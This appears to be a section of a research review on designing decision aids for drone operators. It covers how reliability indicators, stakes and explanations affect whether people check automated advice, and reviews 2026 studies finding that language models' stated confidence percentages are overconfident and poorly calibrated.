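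Operators can also ignore a clear drop in an aid's displayed reliability. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people used a drone that could inspect roads for potholes automatically. When the weather turned bad, a reliability indicator fell sharply, but people who had only the indicator kept relying on the automatic inspection. Those who also received a prompt when they seemed to trust it too much were better at spotting potholes in the bad weather. A drone aid should probably send a separate message when its confidence falls sharply, instead of relying on the operator to watch a gauge.

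### Stakes, explanations and checking

Whether an aid's confidence matters depends partly on whether the operator checks the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could pay to check its advice with a calculator. When more money was at stake, people checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload.

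When people received more explanation of the advice, they checked less and no longer took extra time over high-stakes decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate. The explanation may have reassured them without helping them find mistakes.

In a later study by Tatasciore and colleagues, people could choose how much explanation to see. The researchers again set bigger penalties for errors on high-risk missions, but this time people were no more accurate on those missions. In the study's two experiments, 16% and 24% of participants never asked for the fuller explanation.

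Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled six experiments in which the aid, not the participant, set the amount of explanation. More explanation made decisions faster and more accurate and lowered workload. Most of the gain came from participants accepting correct advice more often, and they did not reliably get better at rejecting wrong advice.

The type of explanation matters too. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, students learned beforehand that the ship aid took the rules of the sea into account. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study. The explanation may not account for the whole increase, since the designers had also added the rules to the aid's calculations. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested explanations in a harder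 task, where people had to work out which of six ships was following them. Telling people why the aid had highlighted a ship had little effect on their performance.

If higher stakes lead to more checking, an operator who has become more tolerant of risk may check less, because a crash now seems less serious. At the same time, an adaptive aid would be recommending riskier passes. No study seems to have tested this combination. As a precaution, the aid could give the operator something specific to check by showing the weakest part of its estimate first, such as "the last gust reading is four minutes old".

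### Confidence stated by language models

An aid built on a large language model can state its confidence as a percentage, but tests from late 2026 show that these percentages are often much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model gave an average chance of success of 62% for these and solved nine, or 10%. Its probabilities had a larger average squared error than if it had said 50% every time.

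Its ranking of the problems was more useful. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and only 5 of the other 70. If it ranked drone passes equally well, its figures could help an operator decide which strip to look at first, but comparing them with a 10% or 20% threshold would lead to the wrong advice.

Models are also overconfident on tasks easier than solving open problems. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions that included images. All eight were overconfident, with average confidence 10 to 60 percentage points above accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers by models from six companies. In 72% of them, the model had stated more than 80% confidence, so high stated confidence gives an operator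 little protection against a mistake.

A designer could try to correct the confidence figures using past results. If the model's answers are right half the time when its stated confidence is 80%, the aid can display 50%. But *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that calibration depended more on the set of questions than on the model. One GPT-6 model was overconfident by 18 percentage points on average and by 31 points on one type of question. A correction based on searches over farmland might therefore be wrong for searches in a gorge.

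How well a confidence figure is calibrated also depends on how the designer obtains it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that the model assigned internally to each answer were the best calibrated, followed by how often it repeated the same answer when asked again, then confidence expressed in words, and finally stated percentages. All the methods worked better in English than in the other languages, so a rescue team working in another language may get less reliable figures. Further training does not reliably improve calibration, since *Position* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning made it worse.

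These tests measured whether answers were correct, not whether drones crashed, and some developers have since released newer models. Even so, a language model's stated percentage is a poor estimate of crash risk, which is another reason to calculate that risk separately and use the model only to explain it.

Checking the calculated risk would still take a lot of data. To measure a 15% crash rate to within about 5 percentage points, a designer needs around 200 passes under similar conditions, most of which would have to be simulated. Confidence in the advice is even harder to check, because a crash does not prove that the pass was a bad choice for someone who accepted a 20% risk. If a language model outputs "90% sure you should go", designers cannot compare that figure with a crash rate unless the aid records the risk estimate and the operator's threshold separately.
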